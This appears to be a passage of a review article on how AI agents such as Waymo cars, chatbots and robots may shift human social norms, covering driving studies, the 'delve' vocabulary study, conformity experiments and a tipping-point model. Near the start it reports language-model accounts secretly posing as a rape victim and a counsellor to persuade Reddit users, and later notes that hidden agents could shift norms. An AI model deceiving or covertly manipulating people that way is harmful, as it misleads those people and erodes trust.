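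It is also unclear who should choose the norm. Refusing to steal is uncontroversial, but a company that decides what counts as disrespectful in a political argument is taking a side on behalf of millions of users. The rules in the r/science experiment came from the forum's own moderators, who helped to design the study. That doesn't mean the members agreed to them, and in a companion study of Reddit moderators, Matias found that members who complain about moderators often describe them as an oligarchy. Some of Civilbot's critics also objected that it had misread a post or treated a mild opinion as hate.

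People may resent correction from a machine even when they accept the rule. Several participants in Wang and colleagues' study disliked the idea of "a machine attacking a human", especially over a post that was not very hostile. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) observes that people expect a robot's response to fit the seriousness of the breach. That is a reason for restraint rather than silence, since the mild objections in the Battleship experiment did not make the robot significantly less likeable.

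Consent is harder to settle. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly tested language models on its members. Over several months, the models' accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments, in breach of the forum's rules on AI. Some accounts posed as people such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Some replies drew on a model's guesses, based on the recipient's earlier posts, about their age, gender and politics.

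The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, and that the test was only realistic if people didn't know about it. The university's ethics committee issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. They studied persuasion rather than how norms are enforced, but a company or government could use the same method to shift a norm.

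Munger's participants had not consented either. New York University's ethics board approved his experiment, and he argued that a rebuke from a stranger is a normal part of using Twitter. He never told the men about the study, because he thought revealing his identity to people with a record of harassment would put him at risk. One can defend his experiment as a single mild message to people who were abusing others, whereas the members of r/changemyview had done nothing wrong.

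Both experiments nevertheless gave people false evidence about each other. A man who stopped using a slur because a popular white man seemed to object was responding to somebody who did not exist. Disguised agents can make a norm seem widely held when few people hold it. People who discover the deception may also start to doubt real objections. The notice on r/science was not deceptive in this way, because moderators really would remove abusive comments.

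Experiments of this kind can be done without deception. An ethics board at MIT reviewed Matias's study, and he explained it to the community afterwards, though commenters did not consent individually beforehand. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, researchers instead advertised on Reddit for volunteers, surveyed them, and randomly assigned them to six forums created for the study, two of which had moderators who emphasised civility. Volunteers may behave better than other users, but a similar design could place a labelled agent among people who had agreed to take part.

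## What has been observed on roads, in homes and in speech

Matias and Munger could compare people who saw their messages with people who didn't. A company that sends driverless cars into a city or releases a chatbot usually leaves no unexposed group for comparison. Researchers then need another way to separate the agent's influence from other changes at the time, and they have done this better for some effects than for others.

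### Driving behind an automated car

Some of the best-controlled evidence from real cars concerns how people follow the car in front. Mahdinia, Mohammadnazar and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of automated vehicles in mixed traffic*, analysed an experiment in which nine people drove behind an automated car. They drove more steadily and burned less fuel on runs where the car used its own pattern of speeds than on runs where it copied a human driver's. They also had a longer time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed.

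The car in front was automated on every run, so the difference must come from how it moved. But a calm human driver would probably have had the same effect. The drivers behind had less reason to brake, and their views on how people should drive may not have changed.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, tested whether people follow an automated car differently when they can recognise it. Ten drivers made 14 runs each at speeds of up to 60 km/h. When the automated car looked like any other, the researchers detected no difference between how drivers followed it and how they followed a human-driven car. When drivers could recognise it, some drove differently, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to how much each driver trusted the technology. They sorted the drivers into believers, sceptics and people who made no distinction.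 This is only suggestive, because there were just ten drivers and the sorting method produces groups even when the differences are random.

In *Sharing the Road*, Huang, Wen and colleagues used recordings from the cars of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, to compare 229 cases of a person following a Waymo on a highway with 1,246 cases of a person following a human-driven car. People followed the Waymo more closely in slow traffic and kept further back at high speed. Judging by the researchers' estimates, the gap was about 1.5 metres shorter at 30 km/h and about 1.5 metres longer at 110 km/h.

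At speeds above 38 km/h, the time to collision was shorter behind a Waymo than behind a human-driven car. Mahdinia and colleagues had found the opposite, but their lead car stayed below 40 km/h on a test track, so both results may be right. Huang and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to anticipate a Waymo's changes in speed. They couldn't ask the drivers, and they didn't know whether Waymo had changed its software while collecting the recordings.

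### Cutting in front of a car that will stop

Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, said in a TikTok video that she goes first at intersections when she sees a Waymo, even if it isn't her turn. "I know that automatic car is gonna stop," she said, according to InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*. In the game of chicken, refusing to yield is the best response to a driver who always swerves. But one driver's account can't show how common the habit is, or whether she also cuts off human drivers.

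*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's recordings to compare how much space drivers left when they changed lanes in front of a Waymo or a nearby human-driven car. The median distance to the car behind was 7.58 metres in the 706 cases involving a Waymo and 9.57 metres in the 3,172 involving a human-driven car. Drivers were generally going faster when they cut in front of a Waymo, but the difference remained among cases with similar speeds, at 7.51 against 9.25 metres.

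Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be taking advantage of a car that they know will give way, as Soni and colleagues concluded from an earlier field experiment. Or they may have correctly judged that a short gap is less dangerous in front of a car that brakes reliably. A third possibility is that the merging drivers did nothing different. A human driver who sees a neighbour about to change lanes may slow down early, which lengthens the gap before the neighbour crosses the line. If the Waymo slowed down later, the measured gap would be shorter even if the merging driver made the same move.

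Some of the numbers also fit poorly with the idea that drivers were bullying the Waymo. Gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of it (9.1 per cent of cases against 14.4). The merging cars were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, which the researchers interpret as a sign that drivers expected it to give way. However, a faster car in front is pulling away, so the gap was usually growing.

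At least one of the distance figures is also unreliable. For lane changes in front of the Waymo, the median distance was 7.58 metres at the start, but the median of the smallest distance during the lane change was 12.10 metres. The smallest distance in a lane change can't be larger than the distance at its start.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would not reveal spillover. If drivers who learned to push in front of Waymos began to do the same to people, the gaps in front of human drivers would also shrink, and the difference between the two groups would narrow. To detect that, researchers would need to know how much room drivers gave each other before the Waymos came.

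### Whether law-abiding cars slow the traffic

Some people hope that driverless cars will improve human driving. In Streetsblog California's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit*, the planning researcher Marcel Moran argues that American drivers know they are unlikely to get a ticket for driving less than 10 mph over the limit, so they treat the limit plus 10 as the proper speed and resent anyone who goes slower. He would like cities to use the spread of cars that keep to the limit as an opportunity to change this habit.

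That would work only if drivers counted the Waymo as one of them, and they could easily decide instead that only robots drive at 25 mph. A driver stuck behind a Waymo on a single-lane street slows down, but would do the same behind a tractor, without adopting a new rule in either case. Evidence of a changed norm would have to come from drivers with an open road ahead of them.

No one seems to have compared speeding in a city before and after driverless taxis arrived. In Waymo's (2025) analysis of more than a million speed observations on streets in Phoenix and San Francisco, 33 to 49 per cent of human drivers were speeding, depending on the type of road. Axios' *Waymo's monitoring your driving speed in San Francisco* (2023) reported an earlier company figure of 47 per cent for Phoenix roads with a 35 mph limit. These figures cover different roads, so they don't show a trend, but later studies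 could use them as a baseline.

A fall in speeding would also be hard to attribute to the taxis' good example, because San Francisco installed speed cameras. After a year, the share of drivers going at least 10 mph over the limit had dropped by nearly 80 per cent at the camera sites, according to SFMTA's *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026). Moran's account of the habit would predict this, because the cameras removed the tolerance drivers had relied on. Any comparison of the city's speeds before and after Waymo's arrival would need to allow for the cameras.

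Driverless cars are also still rare. A Waymo spokesman quoted by Streetsblog SF (2026) said the company had more than 3,500 cars nationwide, and that New York City alone has over 100,000 for-hire drivers. Many drivers may encounter too few Waymos to change their idea of how people drive.

One small episode from New York suggests that software that obeys the speed limit has little influence on human drivers, even those who work for the company behind it. Streetsblog NYC (*Tuesday's Headlines*, 2026) had been following the records of several Waymo cars when the company's permits for automated testing expired on 1 April and human drivers took over. One of the cars then received nine speed-camera tickets in about five weeks. The outlet tracked only a handful of cars and can't identify the drivers, but they were working for a company that advertises that its software obeys the limit.

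### Cars that adopt local customs

Waymo was making its cars drive more like humans while people wondered whether the cars would make human drivers more careful. SFist describes Waymos starting to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has almost cleared the road, which is technically against the rules but common among human drivers. *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that they will now also cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. It also includes a second-hand report of one that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping.

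David Margines, a product director at Waymo, told the San Francisco Chronicle that assertive drivers are more predictable because they "do things that you expect other humans on the road to do". In Bicchieri's terms, Waymo is fitting its cars to drivers' existing empirical expectations of each other. Human custom is shaping the machines in this case, and the company's own account of its engineering is fairly direct evidence of that.

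Waymo has reasons for this beyond shortening trips. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) had 50 New Yorkers drive in virtual reality through intersections without traffic lights, where they met automated cars that always yielded, never yielded, or responded to them in a way the software had learned from human drivers. The responsive cars caused less stress and hesitation than the others. A car that always yields may tempt someone like Rojas, but it can also leave other people unsure what it is waiting for.

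The change weakens the hope that Waymos will set an example, because a car that bends a rule the way people usually do makes bending it seem normal. It also makes the effect of Waymos harder to study. If drivers cut in front of them less often next year, the drivers may have become more considerate, or they may have noticed that the cars no longer always yield.

### A made-up word at home

Parents have worried that children who order a voice assistant around will start to speak to people the same way. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied this with 22 children aged five to ten in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* Each child talked to an animated character on a tablet, which a hidden researcher controlled. The character told the child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that the child could say "bungo" to make it speed up. The researchers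 invented the word so that no child could have learned it elsewhere.

Each child then talked to a second character, to a parent and to a researcher, all of whom spoke more slowly at some point without mentioning the word. The parents tried this again later at home.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| The second character | 77% |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 68% |
| A parent, at home | 55% |
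| An unfamiliar researcher | 18% |

So most of the children carried a way of speaking from a machine to a person. With their parents they used the word warmly and playfully, which they had not done with the character, and some families came to treat it as a private joke. In an article from the University of Washington (2021), Hiniker said that the children had not started treating their parents like robots, but that talking to an agent might still influence a child's tone or choice of words in subtler ways.

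The difference between parents and the researcher suggests that children this young already judge which listeners a way of speaking suits. That would limit how far bad manners could spread from a voice assistant. However, the parent had been in the room when the character taught the word, so the child knew the parent would understand it. The researcher came last in every session and spoke slowly for only three questions, which gave the child fewer chances to use the word. And because every child learned "bungo" from an agent, the study can't show whether they would have repeated it more or less often if a person had taught it.

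"Bungo" also has no history as a rude word, so the children broke no rule of politeness by saying it to their parents, whereas a child who stops saying "please" does break one. The study shows that children can pick up a phrase from an agent within minutes, but the parents worry about the effect of years of giving orders to something that never objects.

### "Delve"

The strongest evidence of an agent's influence on a large population concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words unusually often, especially "delve". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, asked whether people had begun to say these words aloud. They chose speech because a writer can paste in a sentence from ChatGPT without adopting its vocabulary.

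To identify the words, the researchers had OpenAI's models polish thousands of human-written abstracts, emails, essays and other texts, and noted which words became more common. They then searched for those words in 824,634 English-language podcast episodes, published between 2017 and April 2026, that their software had classified as unscripted conversation.

Words come in and out of fashion anyway, so the researchers had to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. Using a method called synthetic control, they built a weighted average of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, choosing the weights so that the average tracked the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then used the average's later course to predict how many podcast episodes would contain "delve" each month. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months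 after the release, the word appeared in an average of 44 per cent more episodes than predicted, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 22 to 63 per cent.

| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, where speakers probably have less contact with ChatGPT's prose, the word became slightly less common over the same 13 to 18 months.

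The timing of the rise counts against the possibility that English was already moving towards such words and ChatGPT merely picked up the trend. When the researchers reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, the words it favoured showed no comparable acceleration. The rise also went beyond "delve", so a separate fashion for that one word could not explain it. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common after the release, although the increase was statistically credible for only 13. The rise was concentrated among the words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly.

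It is harder to be sure that all of these words were spontaneous. The researchers' software judged each episode by a section from the middle, but the word counts appear to cover the whole recording. A host who read out an introduction written by ChatGPT ("today we delve into...") and then chatted freely for an hour could have added to the count without adopting the word. Some speakers will also have picked up the word from articles or colleagues rather than from a chatbot, though that would still be an indirect influence of ChatGPT.

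Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's own speech. Participants played a guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The synonym was chosen at random, so this is convincing evidence that the chatbot caused the difference. However, the experiment tested the effect after only three minutes, and people copy each other's words to a similar degree.

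The later fall of "delve" may be more relevant to norms than its rise. The decline began around the time OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, free to use, and later models used the word less. But people ended up saying it less often than they had before the rise, whereas simply no longer hearing it from ChatGPT should only have returned them to their earlier rate. In the sample from all categories, the fall below the predicted level was much larger than the earlier rise, though its confidence interval is wide (from 7 to 57 per cent below). Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" after the press and social media made it known as a sign of AI writing.

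If so, people may now expect others to think less of them for using a chatbot's word, which is a normative expectation. However, the researchers did not ask speakers why they had dropped the word. Other words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed more common than before, perhaps because fewer people recognise them as signs of AI.

Picking up a word is a much smaller change than changing an ethical norm. A podcaster who says "delve" wrongs nobody, and her using the word doesn't depend on whether others think she should. The change was also unusually easy to detect, because for about 18 months most chatbot users were talking to the same model, that model had a recognisable vocabulary, and podcasts had already been recording conversations for years.

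Researchers have no such record of how drivers treated each other at four-way stops before Waymo's cars arrived. The evidence described so far on lying, sharing and willingness to apologise comes from tasks that researchers set, mostly within a single session. Outside the laboratory, the trials on Reddit and Twitter came closest to measuring an ethical norm, but they recorded what people wrote, not what they expected of one another.

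## How individual effects could change the norm of a whole population

Suppose the drivers in a town usually stop to let cars out of side streets, and a company sends in delivery vans that never do. A driver who often sees this may stop less often himself. If other drivers take no notice of him, the effect ends there. But if each of them stops only as long as enough others do, his lapse makes the next driver a little less willing to stop, and the custom could disappear even among people who have never seen one of the vans.

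Experiments give some reason to expect effects on individuals to die out. In Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, the benefit of a cooperative first partner was gone within five rounds, and the generous programs that Suri and Watts placed in a network did not make people further away more generous. But small changes can also accumulate for a long time before a population's norm shifts.

### Why a norm can hold at 10 per cent and collapse at 20

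A simple model, with numbers chosen purely for illustration, can produce both outcomes. Each driver stops for others only if the share of vehicles she sees stopping is above her personal threshold. The thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so about two thirds of drivers need to see between 45 and 75 per cent compliance. Let *h* be the share of human drivers who comply and *q* the share of encounters that are with vans. The vans never stop, so drivers observe compliance of (1 − *q*)*h*. In the next round, the share of people who comply is

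*h*′ = Φ(((1 − *q*)*h* − 0.6) ÷ 0.15)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

If all drivers comply at the start and 10 per cent of encounters are with vans, drivers see 90 per cent compliance. That is two standard deviations above the average threshold, so 97.7 per cent of drivers keep complying. They then see 88 per cent compliance, a few more stop complying, and drivers' compliance settles at about 96 per cent. If 20 per cent of encounters are with vans, drivers' compliance falls to 91 per cent, then 80, 61, 22 and almost zero.

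| Share of encounters with vans | Human compliance in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 11% | 95% |
| 13% | Almost none |
| 20% | Almost none |

The difference comes from the shape of the bell curve. Few drivers have thresholds close to 100 per cent, so when observed compliance drops from 100 to 99 per cent, fewer than one in a thousand stops complying. Many have thresholds near 60 per cent, so a drop from 60 to 59 per cent makes 27 in a thousand stop. Small losses therefore shrink from round to round when compliance is near 100 per cent and grow when it is near 60. The tipping point, the share of vans beyond which the custom breaks down, is just under 12 per cent.

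Near the tipping point, the early signs of collapse are easy to miss. With 13 per cent vans, compliance is still about 90 per cent after six rounds, but it falls to almost zero after fifteen. An observer who looked at the town in the first few rounds would see a slightly weaker custom and might expect it to last.

If the company withdraws the vans, the custom recovers only if at least two thirds of drivers still comply. In the town with 20 per cent vans, withdrawal would work after the second round, when compliance is at 80 per cent, but not after the third. Drivers who see nobody stopping have no reason to start. The company could then try vans that always stop, but it would need them in about 35 per cent of encounters to bring the custom back, roughly three times the smallest share that can destroy it.

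Different thresholds would change all these figures. The model also covers only empirical expectations. A driver who still believed that her neighbours disapproved of driving past might keep stopping even when few others did. She might also pay more attention to the people on her own street than to the average across town.

### How much weight people give to agents

In the model so far, people count a van exactly as they would count a human driver. If they give it half as much weight, observed compliance becomes 0.8*h* ÷ (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.89*h*, when 20 per cent of encounters are with vans. Human compliance then settles at about 95 per cent instead of collapsing, though 20 per cent is just below the tipping point of about 21 per cent. The tipping point rises as people give the vans less weight, reaching about 35 per cent at a quarter of the weight. If people ignore the vans altogether,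 no number of them can break the custom.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues measured something close to this weight in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). They repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a participant hears several other people say which of three lines matches a fourth, then gives their own answer. The right answer is obvious, but on 12 of the 18 trials the others all give the same wrong one. Sixty adults did the task alone, with three people who were in on the experiment, or with three small humanoid robots.

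On those 12 trials, the adults' odds of answering correctly were about 80 per cent lower with the human group than alone. Of their mistakes, 83 per cent matched the group's answer, compared with about half expected by chance, since there were only two wrong lines to choose from. The robots had no significant effect. Given the standard error, they could still have lowered the odds by more than a third, so a modest influence is possible, but it would be much weaker than that of people.

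Children aged seven to nine did follow the robots. The 22 who sat with robots made more mistakes on the trials where the robots were wrong than the 21 who worked alone, and 74 per cent of those mistakes matched the robots' answer. They did no worse when the robots were right, so the mistakes weren't just due to the distraction of having new robots in the room. No children did the task with other children, so we can't tell whether robots influenced them less than their friends would have. Vollmer and colleagues also accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots.

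In Asch's task, people go along with a wrong answer mostly because they don't want to stand out. The adults seem not to have minded disagreeing with small robots. That suggests they would give little weight to what a robot appears to approve of, but it is weaker evidence of how they respond when an agent's actions affect them. In Verginer and colleagues' herding experiment, where a player's earnings depended on the crowd's choices, telling people that the crowd consisted of bots changed their cooperation by only about one percentage point. Similarly, a driver has to take account of vans that won't stop, whether or not she approves of how they drive. An agent could therefore have considerable influence on people's empirical expectations and almost none on their normative ones.

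People may also struggle to settle on shared practices with agents, even when both sides try. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described ambiguous figures to each other over 50 rounds, with each figure appearing five times. Two people usually develop a short name for a figure, such as "the ice skater". The table shows how often partners picked the right figure and how many words they used.

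| Pair | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Words at first | Words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | In between | About 30 |

GPT-5 tended to describe the figures geometrically and often did not adopt the names that people proposed. When the researchers instructed it to use short comparisons, as people do, its messages became as brief as human ones, and 59 per cent of its partners thought it was human. However, human-AI pairs still made more mistakes than human pairs and reused fewer of each other's words.

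In this game, agents and people each developed conventions among themselves but largely failed to share them with each other. If the same were true of norms, agents would influence people less than they do in the model at full weight. But these conventions were names for shapes, and Yakura and colleagues found that people do pick up a chatbot's choice of an ordinary word such as "mug". The failure also seems to lie partly with GPT-5, which did not adjust its descriptions to people based on whether the last one had worked, so the result does not show that people refuse to learn from agents.

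### Tipping a group in the laboratory

Thresholds and tipping points also appear in experiments with people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people and placed them in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs and named a picture of a face. They earned money if both chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own partner's choice, yet every group soon agreed on a name.

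The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent of the other members were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to make the new name catch on.

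Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people use whichever name has worked best with their recent partners. Suppose a player remembers her last 12 partners, and everyone except the confederates still uses the old name. If confederates make up 15 per cent of the group, the chance that at least half of those partners used the new name is only about 0.5 per cent. If they make up 25 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. Anyone who switches as a result makes the new name more common, which causes more people to switch.

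The critical share may differ from 25 per cent in other settings, as the researchers acknowledge, and earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. The players in the experiment had no attachment to the old name and lost nothing by switching once enough others had. Sharing money or telling the truth against one's own interest always means giving something up, so people have a reason to abandon these norms that the players did not have with names. A smaller group of agents might therefore be enough to weaken such a norm, while a larger one might be needed to establish it.

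The players also could not tell that some members were confederates, and presumably gave them the same weight as anyone else. Someone who wants agents to have this influence would therefore have a reason to hide that they are agents. Centola and colleagues expect their findings to apply to organisations and governments that plant people in online communities, and mention the commenters whom the Chinese government is believed to have used on the social network Weibo. Programs are cheaper than paid commenters, so it is easier to fill a quarter of a small forum with them.

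### Populations made up only of language models

Two other papers describe similar games between copies of language models. They are relevant to what large numbers of agents might do before people interact with them, but they are not evidence about how human norms change, because no people took part.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same letter. Populations of 24 agents agreed on a letter without central direction. The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the established letter ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was established. One population abandoned its established letter without any pressure.

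Models' preferences for particular letters explain much of this range. Some of these preferences did not appear in agents tested alone, and developed only as agents reacted to each other's choices. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined how such preferences depend on group size. They recorded how a model responds to every possible short history of the game, then used those responses to simulate much larger populations choosing between two words.

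When three simulated copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time. Groups of 10 did so 72 per cent of the time, groups of 100 did so 98 per cent of the time, and groups of 1,000 almost always did. In another case, a single copy of a Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In both cases, testing one agent would not have revealed what a large group would choose.

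Agents that deal mostly with each other, for instance to negotiate prices or arrange deliveries, could therefore settle on practices that nobody chose. Since they would all be doing the same thing, they might then act among people much as the confederates did. But unlike the confederates, who never gave up their name, agents may adapt to the people around them. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which agents reached consensus by adopting the popular view, and on follow-up work suggesting that this can lead them to accept wrong answers.

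### Agents that react to people

Agents that adapt to the behavior around them can stabilize a norm or speed up its collapse. In the town with the vans, a van that stopped whenever most other vehicles did would support the custom of stopping while most drivers followed it, but would speed up its decline once most no longer did.

Such an agent can also give people a reason to cooperate. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024), a simulation from Michigan State University, placed agents in groups of five, where each player either puts a dollar into a common pot or keeps it. If the pot is multiplied by 4 and shared equally, a player who contributes gets back only 80 cents of her dollar, a loss of 20 cents. But if one of the other four players is an agent that copies her, her decision to contribute adds two dollars to the pot instead of one,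 so she gets back $1.60, a gain of 60 cents.

*AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026) reports a simulation in which agents that copied the players lowered the return at which cooperation took hold. Agents that always cooperated had essentially no effect on the players, who could benefit from the agents' contributions without making their own. The result was worse when players controlled the agents, because they had the agents contribute and kept their own money.

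The "humans" in the study were simulated players who adopted whichever strategy had the highest payoff, although the university's announcement, Kish's *Can AI make society less selfish?* (2026), describes the agents as overriding "natural human greed". The researchers warn against applying the result directly to the real world. In Shirado and Christakis's network experiment with real people, bots that copied their neighbour's last move did not stop cooperation from declining. Even if copying did work, it would work by changing the payoff for cooperating, so people might stop cooperating if the agents left.

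Another simulation suggests that agents could strengthen a norm more effectively by enforcing it than by setting an example. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) modelled the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Their simulated people offered either half of the sum or a tenth. A stingy proposer keeps nine-tenths if the recipient accepts, while a fair one always keeps half, so stingy offers earn less on average once more than four in nine recipients refuse them.

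Agents that refused stingy offers spread fairness among both proposers and recipients. Agents that made fair offers did much less, because recipients who never see a stingy offer gain nothing from being willing to refuse one. When simulated people nearly always copied whoever earned more, it took about 58 refusing agents alongside 100 human recipients to establish fairness, and agents that only made fair offers failed completely. The most efficient agents made fair offers only to recipients who would have refused anything less. Designers might hesitate to copy this approach, because it teaches people to insist on fairness by giving the least to those who don't.

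Song and colleagues also assume that people imitate a successful agent as readily as a successful person. Their figures depend on this assumption, just as the collapse with 20 per cent vans does.

Agents may be more easily swayed by others' choices than people are, which would make them spread whatever is already spreading. According to Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, Feng, Hitz and colleagues gave five language models two questionnaires that people had answered in earlier studies. The questionnaires, one about energy policy and the other about switching to a new messaging app, stated how many others had already chosen an option. The models generally needed fewer such examples than people did before choosing the same option.

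The researchers, who published in the journal *npj Complexity* in November 2026, then ran 155,520 simulations on 18 friendship networks of American teenagers. A choice spread further as they replaced more members with agents, and even a fairly small share of agents made a difference. However, the human answers concerned the influence of other people, so the simulation doesn't show how much weight people give to agents, such as whether someone would switch apps because several agents had.

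### When a few models advise everyone

Most simulations treat each agent as a separate influence. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that agents belonging to the same company may act together. Even if they don't coordinate, copies of one model tend to give similar answers, and a few companies supply most of the chatbots people use.

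Suppose each chatbot shifts its users' compliance with some norm by 5 percentage points, up or down with equal probability. If 1,000 unrelated chatbots each served an equal part of the public, their effects would nearly cancel out, and average compliance would typically move by 5 ÷ √1000, or about 0.16 points. With four chatbots it would typically move by 2.5 points, and with one it would move by 5.

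The timing of lapses matters too. In the town where 10 per cent of encounters are with vans, compliance settles at 96 per cent and recovers from small drops. But if a popular navigation app told its users not to stop, and compliance fell to 80 per cent in a single round, the custom would collapse. The same number of lapses spread over many rounds would do no lasting harm, because compliance would recover in between. A company's model update could cause a sudden change of this kind, because everyone who uses the model gets the new version at about the same time.

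The model people use can determine the direction of the effect. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, asked two chatbots 100 times each for advice on a public goods game with 20 tokens. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended nothing in 43 cases and everything in 54. A population that relied on ChatGPT for such decisions would learn to expect free-riding, while one that relied on Gemini would often see people contribute everything.

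Correlated advice can even help when people need to do the same thing. Atella-Suri and Kube also asked Gemini and ChatGPT about a game in which four people each put up to 20 hours into a joint project, and everyone's return depends on the smallest contribution. Each person earns 32 coins if all four put in 20 hours, and 20 coins if nobody puts in any. Gemini recommended the full 20 hours in 95 of 100 cases and ChatGPT in only 11. Four people who each followed Gemini's advice would all put in 20 hours about 81 per cent of the time. If one of them followed ChatGPT's advice instead, that would happen about 9 per cent of the time.

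A company could deliberately strengthen a norm through its assistant, for example by having it mention the other person's side whenever a user asks about a quarrel. This could reach more people at once than any campaign. The company could also weaken the norm by accident, and once compliance had fallen far enough, correcting the model might not restore it.

### Suspecting that others use AI

An agent can also affect people who never use it or meet it. Atella-Suri and Kube tested this in April 2026 with participants from the University of Bonn's subject pool. They told 161 people that they were not allowed to consult AI. About half learned that the same rule applied to the rest of their group, while the others learned that it did not apply to everyone, so some members might be using AI. All of them then played the public goods game and the joint project once each. The table shows the averages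 for the public goods game, out of 20 tokens.

| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Own contribution | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| What she expected others to give | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| What she thought appropriate | 7.26 | 6.47 |
| What she thought others considered appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |

People gave an average of 2.14 tokens less when others might be using AI. The paper reports this as a reduction of about 29 per cent, but it is 22 per cent of the 9.53 tokens they gave otherwise. The evidence for the reduction is also modest. The P value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted a fall. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from just below zero to about 4.4 tokens.

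The last row shows a much clearer fall (P < 0.001), this time in a normative expectation, which few experiments on agents have measured. Participants earned more if they guessed the others' views correctly, so they had a reason to answer carefully. Neither their own views nor what they expected others to give changed significantly. The mere possibility that others were consulting AI seems to have led participants to think the group's standard was lower.

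The pattern was different in the joint project. People put in 10.4 hours instead of 12.6 when others might be using AI. The effort they considered appropriate and the effort they expected from others both fell significantly, but their guesses about what others considered appropriate did not. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that effort would rise, because AI might help people see that everyone gains by working hard. Participants also felt less close to group members who might use AI, which could explain why they held back in both games.

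Another possible explanation is resentment. The people who suspected others of using AI had also just learned that others were exempt from a rule that applied to them. They might also have given less if the others had been allowed to use a calculator instead of AI. Testing a group in which everyone was free to use AI but some chose not to would separate the effect of suspicion from that of unequal treatment. The result also contrasts with Dvorak and colleagues' finding that people did not become less cooperative when they were merely unsure whether a partner's decision came from a language model.

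If suspicion does have this effect, it could erode a norm without any agent behaving badly. Between 73 and 80 per cent of the participants were conditional cooperators. In a repeated game, they would see the lower contributions, take them as confirmation of their suspicion, and give still less. This would happen even if the other players had not consulted a chatbot, or had consulted one that told them to be generous.

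People could also be too pessimistic about what AI recommends, and telling them what it actually recommends might help. If the members of a group knew they had all been advised to cooperate, they would have a reason to expect cooperation from each other. Atella-Suri and Kube suggest shared recommendations and equal access to AI as possible remedies, but have not tested them. Suspicion might even support some norms. A used-car seller who assumes that buyers will check his claims with an assistant has a good reason to mention that the car was in an accident, even if none of them would have checked.

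## How a shift in norms could be measured

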